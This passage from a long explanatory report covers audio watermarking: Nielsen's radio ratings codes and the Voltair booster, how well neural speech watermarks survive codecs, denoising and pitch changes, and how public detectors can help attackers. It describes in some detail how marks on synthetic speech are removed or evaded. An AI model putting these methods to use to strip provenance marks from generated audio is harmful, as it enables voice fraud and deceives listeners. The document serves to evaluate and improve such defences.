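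Matt O'Grady, a Nielsen executive, told Radio World that the system gave stations a level playing field and "nobody should be interfering with that," but he did not tell stations to remove the Voltair device. The Canadian ratings organisation Numeris asked stations to remove it while it ran tests. Media Confidential's *Canadian "Ban" on Voltair May Not Be Permanent* (2015) reports that Numeris's chief executive considered "banned" too strong a word. If Nielsen was right about where the benefit lay, Numeris had more reason than Nielsen to act quickly, because Canadian ratings use the average minute instead of the average quarter-hour.

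### Nielsen strengthens its own codes

Nielsen also upgraded its encoders to hide stronger codes in the same programmes. In laboratory tests, the number of codes detected per minute rose from 1 to 2.5. If detections occur at random moments, an average of 1 per minute leaves 37% of minutes with none, while 2.5 leaves only 8%. In difficult conditions, the new encoders raised the share of quarter-hours credited to 100%, from as low as 69% for some speech.

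Nielsen then tried the upgrade on 19 stations in Washington and Baltimore. Each broadcast the old and new codes together, on separate layers, so the same meters could record both from the same programmes. This was a good design, since neither a change in the panel nor a popular programme could favour one encoder. On average, the quarter-hour audience was 15% larger with the new codes. Gains were greatest in the daytime and among people aged 35 and over. After rounding, the published rating would have risen by a tenth of a point in about 40% of the cases examined. (Country Aircheck listed a "39% overall increase", which probably refers to this share of cases.)

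The two markets switched to the upgrade on 12 October 2015, and Nielsen planned to finish the national rollout by December. Media Confidential (2015) reported that Baltimore's measured audience in November was 26% larger than a year earlier, at 208,100 compared with 165,200. The upgrade can't account for all of that increase, because the figure had been growing since August.

### Missing listeners or phantom ones

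If all the extra listening in the field test was real, the old codes had missed 15 of every 115 listeners, or about 13%. O'Grady rejected that reading. He told Inside Radio that Nielsen had designed the meter for certain levels of background noise and was now adapting it to harder conditions. Harker said in RBR's *Nielsen Challenged on eCBET* that Nielsen ought to apologise for missing 1.4 million quarter-hours of radio.

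Blesser gave two possible explanations for Voltair's effect. Either it recovered listeners whom the meters had missed, or it created "phantom listeners" by registering codes when nobody could hear the programme. Both explanations also fit the 15% gain from Nielsen's upgrade, because stronger codes reach more meters in either case. Telling them apart would require asking people carrying meters what they could hear when a code arrived. Blesser called for public experiments on when people and meters lose the signal. Nielsen declined to publish its Voltair test results, though it offered to show them privately to clients' engineers.

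Much of the gain seems more likely to have come from listeners the old system had missed, because speech carried the old codes so poorly. According to Radio World's *Radio Show*, Nielsen's chief engineer, Arun Ramaswamy, also acknowledged that the old system had varied too much between listening environments. If hard conditions were common enough to account for a 15% rise in ordinary ratings, they are hard to dismiss as rare extremes, as Nielsen had done when it discussed Voltair. Some of the gain may still be phantom listening, which neither company had a financial interest in finding in its own product.

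Even if every added listener was real, advertisers might have to pay more for the same audience, as Blesser acknowledged, because the newly counted people had already been hearing the advertisements.

### Voltair after the upgrade

O'Grady had predicted that stronger encoding would remove the need for Voltair. Geoff Steadman, the president of 25-Seven, said Nielsen's new system "kind of sounds like a Voltair", though he had not seen the details. Telos Alliance, the manufacturer, reported in *Voltair Still Gives You a Ratings Advantage* (2016) that one FM talk and music station had ratings 7.8% higher in quarter-hours with the device than in those without it. The difference at an AM news and talk station was 10.3%.

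Switching the device on and off at one station is a reasonable test if the "on" periods don't always fall at the same point in the hour, when the station might be playing its best songs. But the company chose these two examples from what it called many tests, and gave no margins of error. Radio World later described four-week tests at pop, adult contemporary and country stations, all of which gained, again according to the manufacturer. These results make it plausible that the device still helps, but they don't establish how much it helps on average.

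The Telos Alliance was also now the one complaining about sound quality. It said that Nielsen's enhanced encoding produced audible artifacts, which Voltair's maker would try to reduce. Nielsen maintained that its codes were inaudible.

### When a genuine mark gives a false count

None of these disputes involved forged codes. Nielsen's worry about unintelligible listening concerned genuine codes from stations that were on the air. If a code carries further than the programme, the meter identifies the station correctly, but the ratings company may wrongly conclude that someone was listening, so a station could inflate its measured audience with genuine codes.

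AI speech can create a similar problem by accident. If someone records a conversation while a radio in the background plays a marked synthetic voice, a detector may correctly find the mark even though the people talking are human. A detector that shows which moments carry a mark would not resolve this if the voices overlap.

Voltair also shows that the owner of a recording can make a mark easier to detect after it is embedded, much as an attacker can make it harder. A monitor that shows how well the detector is reading the mark helps both the owner and the attacker. Nielsen planned to give every PPM station such a monitor in 2016. The monitors would help engineers find faulty encoding, but would also let programmers see which material carried codes best.

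The bias against speech matters for anyone who uses watermarks to estimate how much synthetic audio a platform carries. Suppose two AI speech companies each supply 10,000 marked clips, and the detector finds 95% of the marks in the first company's steady narration but only 60% in the second's short, hesitant dialogue. The first company would appear to supply 58% more clips than the second. Correcting the count would require detection rates for each kind of speech, measured on clips whose origin the testers know.

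## How neural speech watermarks hold up in removal tests

Most neural speech watermarks survive MP3 compression and simple filtering, but few survive software that rebuilds the speech from a compact description of it. Several groups have shown this since 2024 by processing marked clips in many ways and counting how often the detector still finds the mark. Their evidence is much broader than the SDMI contest's, which had only one target clip per watermark. In 2026 other groups trained marks to survive such rebuilding, with considerable but incomplete success.

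### Three schemes in 2024, nine in 2025

*AudioMarkBench* tested AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre on 20,000 five-second clips in 25 languages and another 20,000 clips from English audiobooks. The researchers set each detector's threshold to keep both misses and false alarms below 1% on undamaged clips, then kept that threshold while applying 15 kinds of distortion.

The marks withstood echoes, filtering and changes of tempo, which their designers had largely trained them to survive. They did much worse against two neural codecs, EnCodec and SoundStream, and against Opus, a conventional codec that many internet calls use. These codecs often made the marks undetectable while leaving the sound acceptable. AudioSeal held up best overall. WavMark did worst, since even noise or MP3 compression could remove its mark without spoiling the clip. In a smaller test with 200 clips per scheme and dataset,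 an attacker with full access to the detector's internals could make the detectors of all three schemes miss every mark.

The benchmark also found that, under added noise, the detectors missed marks more often in women's speech than in men's. For AudioSeal, chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a million tests. Age made no consistent difference. A platform that used such a detector to count synthetic clips would undercount female voices in noisy recordings, much as the radio meters undercounted speech.

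Wen and colleagues then tested nine schemes, including four that do not use neural networks. They applied 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings to more than 200,000 marked clips of speech and singing. Changing the pitch defeated all nine schemes, cutting the share of correctly read bits below 60% (guessing gives 50%). The clips could still score above 4 out of 5 on ViSQOL, an automatic measure of sound quality. The Timbre scheme did best, withstanding nearly every other distortion of the signal.

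Voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, reduced detection to chance for every scheme tested against it. So did giving a marked clip to a speech generator as a sample of the voice to imitate. But when the generator was trained on recordings that carried Timbre's mark, its imitations carried the mark too, and the detector read nearly every bit correctly. Timbre was the only scheme to achieve this, as its designers had intended.

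Wen and colleagues conclude that these AI methods do little harm to sound quality, but they used a generous standard, counting any score above half of the original as fairly good. The marked clips averaged 4.17 on PESQ before the attacks and at most 2.33 afterwards. Their results also include two speaker-similarity scores above 1, which is impossible for the cosine measure they name. The survey's pitch-change results are more convincing evidence that marks can be removed with little loss of quality, because those clips still sounded good.

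### MP3 compression and neural codecs

O'Reilly and colleagues focused on software that rebuilds speech. They tested five watermarking schemes on 200 five-second studio recordings of speech by ten men and ten women. Three of the schemes were AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre. The fourth, MaskMark, strengthens or weakens parts of the spectrogram. In the fifth, Collaborative, designed by Juvela and Wang, the vocoder (the program that turns a spectrogram into sound) also adds the mark.

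The table shows the percentage of marked clips that each detector found at a 1% false positive rate. Where the researchers tried several programs or settings of the same type, it shows the lowest and highest results.

| Processing | Timbre | WavMark | AudioSeal | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Opus compression | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
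| Simulated room echo | 100 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 83 |
| Slight change of speed | 27 | 0 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Slight change of pitch | 17 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 71 |
| Rebuilding by a vocoder (5 programs) | 80–100 | 0 | 0–47 | 38–100 | 4–81 |
| Neural codecs, higher bitrates (4) | 56–99 | 0 | 1–100 | 15–64 | 26–69 |
| Neural codecs, lowest bitrates (4) | 1–6 | 0 | 0–1 | 3–7 | 2–44 |
| Denoising (3 settings) | 0–4 | 0 | 2–4 | 1–3 | 0–1 |

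Four of the five detectors found every mark after MP3 compression, but at most 7% of marks after the neural codecs with the lowest bitrates. Denoising, which treats the mark as noise to remove, left detection at 4% or lower for every scheme, even at its mildest setting.

Denoising brought detection near zero for every watermark tested. The paper concludes the same about low-bitrate codecs, but this overstates the results. Collaborative's detector still found 37%, 41% and 44% of marks after three of the four codecs, although only 2% after the fourth. At the three higher rates, an operator would miss more than half the marked clips, but would still detect far more than the 1% expected from false alarms alone. So at least one mark added by altering the sound could partly survive some low-bitrate codecs.

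Collaborative gained some resistance to resynthesis but became weak against processing that most of the other schemes handled easily. Its detector found only 64% of marks after MP3 compression, 6% after light noise and none after a filter removed the higher frequencies.

The low-bitrate codecs did little harm to the speech by automatic measures. A speech recogniser's transcripts changed by about one character in 100. A speaker-recognition program rated the voice's similarity to the marked clip at 0.85 to 0.88 out of 1 for three of the codecs and 0.77 for the fourth, compared with 0.87 after MP3 compression. Denoising changed the voice more, with scores from 0.63 to 0.81. The researchers didn't test quality with listeners, so a person who knew the speaker might notice changes that these scores don't reflect.

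### Why rebuilding speech erases the mark

Post-hoc marks are hidden in detail that listeners don't notice, and codecs save space by keeping less of that detail. MP3 compression mostly stores the strength of each frequency component more coarsely, but the decoded sound still follows the original waveform closely enough for a detector to find a faint pattern spread over the whole clip.

A low-bitrate neural codec discards much more. Uncompressed CD-quality sound takes about 700,000 bits per second for each channel, and these codecs use only a few thousand, less than 1% of that. This is enough to describe the words, the voice and the intonation, but not the exact waveform. The decoder has learned from other recordings what such speech usually sounds like, so it fills in new detail that sounds right but doesn't contain the mark. O'Reilly and colleagues found that detection generally fell as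 the bitrate fell, while the predicted sound quality stayed high.

The same explanation applies to vocoders and to denoisers that regenerate speech, and it accounts for some of the exceptions. Timbre changes only the magnitudes in the spectrogram and leaves the phase alone. A vocoder starts from a kind of spectrogram, so it can carry much of Timbre's mark into the new waveform, but it usually loses WavMark's and AudioSeal's.

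Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, argue that watermarks and neural codecs "compete for the same space". They reason that if both became perfect, the codec would remove everything listeners can't hear, including the mark. Codecs also usually come last in the processing chain, after the mark has been embedded.

That argument holds for marks that nobody could hear under any conditions, but it doesn't rule out every hidden mark. A 16-bit message over five seconds needs only about three bits per second, which fits in even a very compact description of speech. The message would have to change something that the codec describes, such as the length of a pause or the choice between two equally natural ways of saying a word. A listener could hear the difference by comparing both versions, but would have no reason to suspect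 a mark after hearing only one. Watermarks in a generator's choice of tokens or words are meant to use this kind of variation.

### How the timing weakness differs

Timing changes defeated many marks of the 1990s without erasing them, so a detector such as Kirovski and Malvar's could still find a mark by trying stretched versions of its pattern. This search fails after resynthesis because the new waveform no longer contains the pattern. A company that improves its detector next year might therefore recover marks from clips sped up this year, but it could not recover marks that a low-bitrate codec had discarded.

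In an extreme case, Özer and colleagues found that one inaudible change to the waveform left AudioSeal's decoder reading only 18% of the message's bits correctly. Guessing would get about half right, so the message had survived and the decoder must have been reading most of the bits backwards. After they retrained AudioSeal with this change among the distortions, it read 98% of the bits correctly.

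Slight changes of speed can still make some neural watermarks hard to detect. In O'Reilly and colleagues' test, such a change cut AudioSeal's detection rate to 15% and WavMark's to zero. Wen and colleagues found that pitch changes defeated all nine schemes they tested, but this isn't true of neural watermarks in general, because MaskMark's detector found every mark after changes of speed or pitch. Designers can apparently make marks that survive timing changes, whereas none of the five schemes O'Reilly and colleagues tested held up well against low-bitrate codecs.

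### Finding a mark and reading its message

Published results for AudioSeal after DAC, a widely used neural codec, appear to contradict each other. O'Reilly and colleagues detected every mark, as did Juvela, but in Özer and colleagues' benchmark AudioSeal recovered no complete messages.

Removal tests reached different results mainly because they measured different things. AudioSeal has one output for whether a mark is present and another for the message, and it can still detect the mark when it can't recover the message. Detection is enough for a platform that only wants to label a clip as synthetic, but tracing the clip to a customer or a model requires the message.

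Özer and colleagues tested AudioSeal, SilentCipher, Timbre and WavMark on uncompressed speech, music and environmental sounds. They applied 20 kinds of distortion at two strengths, and five expert listeners helped set the boundary between barely noticeable changes and audible but acceptable ones. None of the four schemes recovered complete messages after the neural codec DAC at either strength. AudioSeal and SilentCipher still recovered none after being retrained with all the distortions, including DAC.

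Retraining worked much better against conventional compression. After retraining with the stronger distortions, the share of SilentCipher messages that survived MP3 compression intact rose from 14% to 85%. Part of this gain came from a stronger mark, because the researchers relaxed the limit on its strength. The mark's level rose from 49 to 32 decibels below the host audio, which is more than 50 times the power.

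Results also differ between versions of the same codec. Wu and colleagues ran AudioSeal-marked audio through two versions of DAC and got detection scores of 0.98 with one and 0.60 with the other, where 0.5 is chance. WavMark's results vary even more, with its detector finding no marks after DAC in O'Reilly and colleagues' test and 99% of them in Juvela's. Juvela's test used another version of the codec, allowed clips of up to ten seconds and gave the detector the start of each message. A claim that a mark survives DAC is therefore of little use without the codec version and test conditions.

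Low scores can also reflect a poor choice of detector. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose detectors on marks from schemes the detectors hadn't been trained on. Both did only slightly better than chance on undamaged clips. Their scores on distorted clips therefore can't show whether the distortion removed a mark, since each scheme's own detector might still have found it.

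### Ordinary handling and deliberate attack

A scheme's worst result matters most against an attacker, who chooses the processing that does the mark most harm. Someone forwarding a voice message doesn't choose processing that way, so the results that matter for ordinary use are those for the processing that calls, rooms and platforms actually apply.

A traditional telephone line carries little sound above about 3,400 hertz. The closest test in O'Reilly and colleagues' study used a filter that removed everything above 4,000 hertz. Four of the five detectors still found every mark, but Collaborative's found none. The same four found every mark after Opus compression. Detection after Opus was much worse in AudioMarkBench, probably because that benchmark included heavier compression and, unlike O'Reilly and colleagues' study, did not reset the detection thresholds for each kind of processing.

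Software for calls and meetings also suppresses background noise. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement*, tested six marks on 200 utterances. After two conventional noise-suppression programs processed the marked speech, with no further attack, average detection was 98% for one and almost 100% for the other. But enhancement programs that convert speech into tokens and generate it again almost completely removed five of the six marks on their own.

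Re-recording speech through the air damages a watermark more than simulated echo does. Wen and colleagues played marked clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them from 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres away. At the shortest distance, WavMark and Timbre remained readable, while accuracy for most of the others fell to chance level. At the longer distances, accuracy for most schemes dropped below 60%. Changing the microphone or loudspeaker made little difference, though many marks had already failed.

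This experiment used only five clips per scheme, too few to give a reliable failure rate. Even if all five had failed, the true survival rate could be as high as 45%, because a mark that survives 45% of the time would still fail all five tests about one time in 20. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that a mark would survive if someone played synthetic speech in a room and recorded it on a phone. Cinavia survived a worse recording, but it had minutes of sound to repeat three bits.

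The evidence for ordinary calls and uploads is better, although most of it comes from simulations of one kind of processing at a time. A real clip might go through noise suppression, a call codec and a platform's own compression in succession, and repeated processing can make marks much harder to detect. Juvela's most broadly trained scheme detected 98% of marks after EnCodec alone, but only 51% after two randomly chosen neural codecs in a row and 22% after three.

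O'Reilly and colleagues warn that platforms may adopt low-bitrate neural codecs because the codecs sound good and save bandwidth. An ordinary upload could then remove a watermark as thoroughly as an attack does now, and the uploader might never know the clip had one.

### Marks trained to survive resynthesis

The best of the seven models Juvela trained was trained with Mimi and SNAC, two codecs that keep good quality at very low bitrates. On 1,000 test clips, it detected 98% of marks after either EnCodec or DAC, neither of which was used in its training. Detection fell to 77% after NanoCodec and 63% after SpeechTokenizer, which were also not used in training. AudioSeal's detector found about 1% of its marks after NanoCodec and about 2% after SpeechTokenizer.

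Juvela suggests that a codec with so few bits forces the embedder to put the mark in a more essential part of the speech. The results fit this explanation only loosely. SpeechTokenizer uses about twice as many bits as NanoCodec but removed more marks, so removal also depends on which parts of the speech a codec keeps.

This robustness seems to have barely reduced sound quality, since listeners rated the marked speech about the same as natural recordings. The trade-off was weaker detection after other kinds of processing. The scheme detected only 25% of marks after reverberation, compared with 82% for AudioSeal and 100% for WavMark, and 69% after a filter removed the higher frequencies, compared with 100% for both rivals. Juvela trained with codecs alone, and adding echoes and filters to the training might recover some of the lost detection.

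Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, mixed the two kinds of training. They took Timbre's design and added filters, noise and one neural codec, FACodec, to its training. They tested the result on 2,620 clips with a threshold fixed on undamaged audio. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of marks found with the share of alarms that are correct and reaches 1 when both are perfect.

CRAW scored 0.987 after EnCodec and 0.826 after TiCodec, neither of which was used in its training. None of the five rival schemes scored above 0.252 after any of the three codecs. If the test had equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips and a 1% false alarm rate, scores of 0.987, 0.826 and 0.252 would mean detecting about 98%, 71% and 15% of the marks. CRAW also scored at least 0.944 after denoising by either of two programs not used in its training.

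The first version paid for this with poor sound. Training against the wider set of distortions raised the EnCodec score from 0.077 to 0.994 in a 200-clip test, but it cut PESQ from 4.02 to 3.06. Chernin and Fetaya then made three changes:

- The detector learned to give some moments more weight than others, so the embedder no longer had to mark every moment equally. This raised PESQ to 3.58.
- After marking a clip, the program restored the original sound in the tenth of the spectrogram where the mark hurt PESQ most. PESQ rose to 4.09, but the TiCodec score fell from 0.948 to 0.684.
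- The program sent each of the ten message bits three times, which brought the TiCodec score back up to 0.838 and left PESQ at about 4.0.

CRAW's final PESQ score is close to Timbre's, but it is weaker evidence of quality because the program used PESQ to decide where to remove the mark, which favoured a good score. Two other measures were less favourable. On the full test set, the mark was 18 decibels below the speech, compared with 28 for Timbre, which makes it about nine times as powerful as Timbre's. A measure of intelligibility also fell from 0.993 to 0.966. A listening test would show how much of this people notice. CRAW's tests also left out pitch changes, which caused the most trouble for Timbre, and reverberation, which caused the most trouble for Juvela's scheme.

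NeuMark, which hides its mark inside a neural codec's code, reduced audio quality the most. Wu and colleagues trained it with EnCodec and tested it on 2,620 utterances. Detection scored 0.98 and 1.00 after the speech was passed through the two versions of DAC, a codec not used in training. But the score fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, after WavTokenizer, a codec that describes each moment of sound with one token instead of several. Wu and colleagues think a single token leaves too little room for a mark.

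That version of NeuMark had a PESQ score of 2.3 against the original recordings, compared with 4.4 for AudioSeal. A second version, designed to match the codec's output instead of the original speech, scored 2.5 but was slightly less robust. As with TraceableSpeech, most of the loss in quality comes from the codec itself.

The three schemes show that the failures of 2025 were partly due to training, though Özer and colleagues' failed retraining might suggest otherwise. The gains carried over to codecs the designers hadn't used, but each scheme did noticeably worse on at least one of them, and an attacker can choose that codec or wait for a new one.

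Better training also can't help clips already in circulation. Wen and colleagues point out that nobody can patch a mark once the audio is published, a problem Verance also had with its discs. A new scheme protects only speech that a company generates after adopting it.

The existing marks still have some use. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that a watermark can deter misuse and help identify synthetic speech even if it doesn't resist every attack. Many people who share a synthetic clip have no reason to remove its mark, and others won't bother. Removal may also be a problem for anyone trying to impersonate a particular person, because the most destructive enhancement programs change the speaker's voice to some extent, as Zhong and colleagues note.

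### The newest attacks and commercial marks

The strongest mark in Zhong and colleagues' test was AlignMark, which uses more energy than the others and follows the structure of the speech more closely. Its detector found 97.5% of marks after EnCodec and 91% after a vocoder. The mark also survived attacks with enhancement programs that rebuild the spectrogram, which almost completely removed the other five marks at the stronger setting. Only programs that generate speech from tokens defeated it, reducing detection to 8% or less. AlignMark also disturbed the speech noticeably more than the other marks did, so its designers gave up some sound quality for this resistance.

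One of the other five was Perth, a commercial mark that Resemble AI's Chatterbox speech generator adds by default. Perth's detector found every mark after the vocoder and 60% after EnCodec. It found 4% or less after deliberate attacks with programs that regenerate the speech.

Ma, Ding and colleagues reported in *ScrambleMark* (November 2026) that their attack evaded the detectors of SynthID, Resemble AI and TrustedAudio, another commercial service, in nearly 97% of cases on average. Listeners rated the resulting speech 4.2 out of 5. If the evasion average weights the three platforms equally, none of them detected more than about a tenth of the attacked clips. Google's published claims about SynthID's robustness may still be correct, since they concern ordinary processing.

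## Public detectors and the theoretical limits of watermarking

A mark on AI speech is of little use to the public unless people have a detector to check for it. But anyone trying to remove the mark can use the same detector to see whether the attempt worked. The Princeton team used SDMI's online oracle this way. According to Freedom to Tinker, an oracle also helped a researcher analyse the watermark in MediaMax, a copy-protection system on Sony's music CDs. AI companies now have to decide who may query their detectors and how much information each result should give. Keeping the detectors private would not guarantee that marks survive, because a 2023 theorem describes conditions under which an attacker can remove any mark without access to a detector.

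### What a detector's answers give away

Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz warned of this problem in the late 1990s, when film and music companies were planning to put detectors in players. In *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998), Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk asked whether someone with a sealed detector could work out the secret inside it, and how much effort that would take. *VOW* (2026) traces recent attacks on text watermark detectors back to this research.

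To recover a watermark's hidden pattern, an attacker needs a marked clip and a detector that gives consistent answers about altered copies of it. Against a simple correlation detector, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of values in the pattern. Guessing the whole pattern at once would be hopeless, because each extra value doubles the number of possibilities. A pattern covering one second of speech has 16,000 values. At one query per value, an attacker could recover it in about four and a half hours using a player that answered once a second, or in 160 days using a website that allowed 100 checks a day.

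If every clip carried the same pattern, an attacker would have to learn it only once. Fletcher says each file from ElevenLabs gets its own pattern, so learning one might not help with the next.

An attacker who wants to get a single clip past a detector may not need to learn the watermark's pattern. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) allowed an attacker 2,000 yes-or-no queries to the detector for each of 200 marked images. Removing Broken-Arrows, an older mark with a secret key, took nearly 15 decibels more distortion (about 30 times as much, measured by power) than removing two neural marks, Videoseal and TrustMark. Gesny and Giboulot suggest that neural detectors have blind spots, where a tiny change to the image alters the detector's result, because they are trained on a limited set of examples.

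A copy of the detector is more useful to an attacker than the ability to query one. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge, using 1,000 five-second speech clips with AudioSeal marks in each case. Attackers who had the detector itself did by far the most damage, increasing detection errors by around 80% while keeping PESQ above 4. Those who had to train an imitation detector did much less.

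### Who can check a clip in 2026

The large AI speech companies don't need to distribute their detectors, because people can upload clips to a website. Google announced its SynthID Detector in May 2025 and at first opened it only to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers. Since October 2026 anyone can use it after signing in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. A Google representative told Simons there was no other way to log in.

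Google's SynthID Detector returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", and for audio it also marks the segments that carry a watermark. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google limits the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. These signatures could help Google notice someone uploading many versions of the same clip within a day.

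OpenAI has a public website that accepts images, audio and PDFs, and an API through which customers' software can submit files. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the API accepts up to 60 seconds of audio and reports whether it found a SynthID mark, and sometimes which model made the clip and when. OpenAI strictly limits the number of requests and forbids customers from using repeated queries to reverse-engineer, remove or evade a watermark.

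OpenAI's *Content Provenance API* lets newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators apply for higher limits, but only for images. It also generally excludes routine commercial fraud prevention, so a bank that wanted to check thousands of suspicious voice messages would have trouble getting permission, even though fraud is one of the main reasons to mark synthetic speech.

ElevenLabs' Audio Detector is free to anyone with an ElevenLabs account. The company says the detector won't find other companies' SynthID marks, and Google's list of supported companies does not include ElevenLabs. A listener with a suspicious clip may therefore have to try at least two websites.

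Speechify, which also sells synthetic voices, offers a check that requires no account. Speechify's *API* explains that California law requires a detection tool that the public can use without visiting a website. The public check gives only a yes or no. Customers with an API key also get a confidence score, which Speechify withholds from the public because "a public score is a gradient to optimise against".

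| Detector | Who can use it | Whose marks it reads | What the answer reveals about audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao | Whether there is a mark, and in which segments |
| OpenAI's website | The public | OpenAI | Whether there is a mark |
| OpenAI's API | Customers with an API key | OpenAI | Whether there is a mark, and sometimes the model and time |
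| ElevenLabs' Audio Detector | ElevenLabs account holders | ElevenLabs | One verdict, from either the mark or the classifier |
| Speechify's open check | Anyone | Speechify | Yes or no |
| Speechify's customer check | Customers with an API key | Speechify | Yes or no, and a confidence score |

Google's segment markings give away more than a single yes or no would. If the segments were five seconds long, for example, one query about a one-minute clip would return 12 answers. But the markings also help a journalist find synthetic words in a genuine interview.

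### How much a yes-or-no answer helps an attacker

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of making detectors for text watermarks public. They compared attackers who had no detector, attackers who saw a detector's yes-or-no answer, and attackers who saw its score for every token.

Having a language model rewrite the text removed one common scheme's mark 70% of the time when the attacker had no detector. A yes-or-no detector raised this to 81%, because the attacker could keep trying until a version passed. It also let the attacker stop sooner, so the text changed slightly less. Access to token scores raised the success rate to 99.9%.

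The scores made a much bigger difference when the attacker could change only about 10% of the words. Removal then succeeded 1.5% of the time without a detector, 1.6% with a yes-or-no answer, and 72% with token scores. Forgery by small edits succeeded 0.2% of the time without a detector, 0.3% with a yes-or-no answer, and 56% with token scores. Milis and colleagues also found that a single overall score for the text was about as dangerous as token scores, because an attacker can change a word and see how the score moves. These results support Speechify's decision to publish the verdict and withhold the score.

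Attackers can often remove a mark from speech without a detector, as they can with text. Denoising and low-bitrate codecs defeated most marks in the tests described earlier, so a public detector could add little to attackers' success rate. It would still help an attacker find the mildest processing that works and confirm that a clip will pass before sending it. That certainty may matter to someone with only one chance to deceive a victim.

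Audio may be more exposed than text in another way, because an editor of text has to replace whole words, while someone altering a recording can change each sample by a tiny amount. A long series of yes-or-no answers from a detector can guide these small changes, as it did with Gesny and Giboulot's images. Milis and colleagues' reassuring figures for yes-or-no answers may therefore not apply to speech.

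### Defences and their cost to the public

With a limit of 50 checks a day, one account would need 40 days to make the 2,000 queries in the image test. Forty accounts could make them in a day, so the limit works only if the company can stop people from opening many accounts. Requiring a login helps, but people must then identify themselves to a large technology company before they can check a recording. Speechify instead limits requests from each network address and caps the total for the whole service, according to its *Verify Watermark*. One heavy user could therefore leave less capacity for everyone else.

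A detector can check a different random selection of the marked values each time. In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, Venkatesan and Jakubowski calculate correlations for many such selections and use the median. An attacker who guesses a few values correctly sees almost no change in the result. In their tests on ten images, ten correct guesses had no useful effect, 32 brought the result to the edge of detection, and complete success took between 64 and 128.

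Each extra value doubles the number of combinations to try. Testing every combination of 10 values takes about 1,000 queries, or less than two minutes if each answer is delayed by a tenth of a second. Testing every combination of 32 values takes more than 4 billion queries, or almost 14 years at the same rate. An ordinary user would hardly notice the delay on a single query. However, a detector of this kind could give different answers about the same borderline clip on different days. The method was also designed for spread-spectrum marks and does not address the blind spots of a neural detector.

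A secret key can protect a watermark's message even when anyone can detect the mark. *KeyBound* (2026), a design for speech, lets anyone check whether a clip carries a mark, but only a verifier with the right key can read the message that identifies whose mark it is. With a wrong key, the message comes out as random bits. This protects the link to a particular speaker or company. It does much less to prevent removal, because an attacker can use the open check to see whether the mark is gone.

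In 1997 Hartung and Girod proposed publishing only part of the key to a video watermark. Milis and colleagues apply the idea to text. Their generator picks each token using one of two keys, chosen at random. The company running it publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret. In normal marked text, the evidence for the two keys is about equal. An attacker who uses the public detector changes only the evidence for the public key, so the company can look for an imbalance. The strongest forgery attack succeeded on almost every text, but this check caught most of the forgeries.

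This design weakens the public detector. Suppose a spread-spectrum mark on speech used each key for half the samples. The full detector's margin for one second was 4 standard deviations in the earlier example, and the public detector's would be 2.8, so people outside the company would need two seconds of speech to reach the confidence the company gets from one. In Milis and colleagues' system, the extra check also doubles the false alarm rate on unmarked text, from 1 to 2 in 1,000. The public still has to ask the company whether a positive result is genuine.

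If a company keeps its watermark key secret, outsiders have to trust its detection results. The company could, for example, run the detector with the wrong key and deny that its generator produced a harmful clip. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *PVMark* (2025) uses such proofs for text watermarks, including SynthID's text version. The company commits to its key in advance, so it can't switch keys later. *PP-Mark* (2026) attaches a proof to marked images so that third parties can verify their origin from public information.

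These proofs protect against a dishonest company, but they also guarantee that an attacker gets a correct answer, so the company can't use false answers to confuse the attacker. *DHMark* (2026) makes a related distinction between public detection, where anyone can look for a mark, and public verifiability, where anyone can check a mark but only an authorised company can create a valid one. Public verifiability gives stronger evidence of origin, but it is harder to achieve in a mark that must survive editing, because a cryptographic signature normally fails if even one bit changes. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic watermark for text is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

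Protecting users' privacy can also make attacks harder to detect. A person checking a confidential recording may not want to send it to Google. *VOW* describes a text detector that can examine a document without revealing its contents to the company running the detector, but then the company can't recognise a series of similar queries from an attacker. Speechify accepts a similar trade-off in its open check by storing nothing about the clips people submit.

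The most sensible design for a public detector of AI speech seems to be a yes-or-no answer with a modest query limit, plus fuller results for newsrooms and investigators who can show why they need them. The detector would keep most of its value for someone checking one voice message but would be of little use for screening a whole platform.

### An attack that needs no detector

An attacker could remove a watermark even if the company keeps its detector private. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) define a weak watermark as one that has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as compression or light editing. A strong watermark has to survive anything an attacker with limited computing power can do without noticeably lowering the quality. They prove that, under certain conditions, strong watermarking of generated content is impossible, even when the attacker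 knows neither the key nor the method.

One condition is that the attacker can judge quality. For text, the attacker must be able to tell whether an altered essay still answers the question as well as the original did, even if it makes different points. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging is usually easier than generating, so an attacker with access to a capable model could use it to grade the results and wouldn't need an unmarked model of the same standard.

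The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. In text, a small open model can do this by replacing a few words at a time. Most replacements may be poor, but the attacker can reject those and try again.

The theorem's last condition is that a long series of small changes can reach a wide range of good answers, and that the end result eventually depends very little on the starting point. Mathematicians call this mixing, by analogy with shuffling cards, where enough random moves make the original order irrelevant. If the changes could turn each good answer into only a few similar ones, the attacker would never get far from the marked text.

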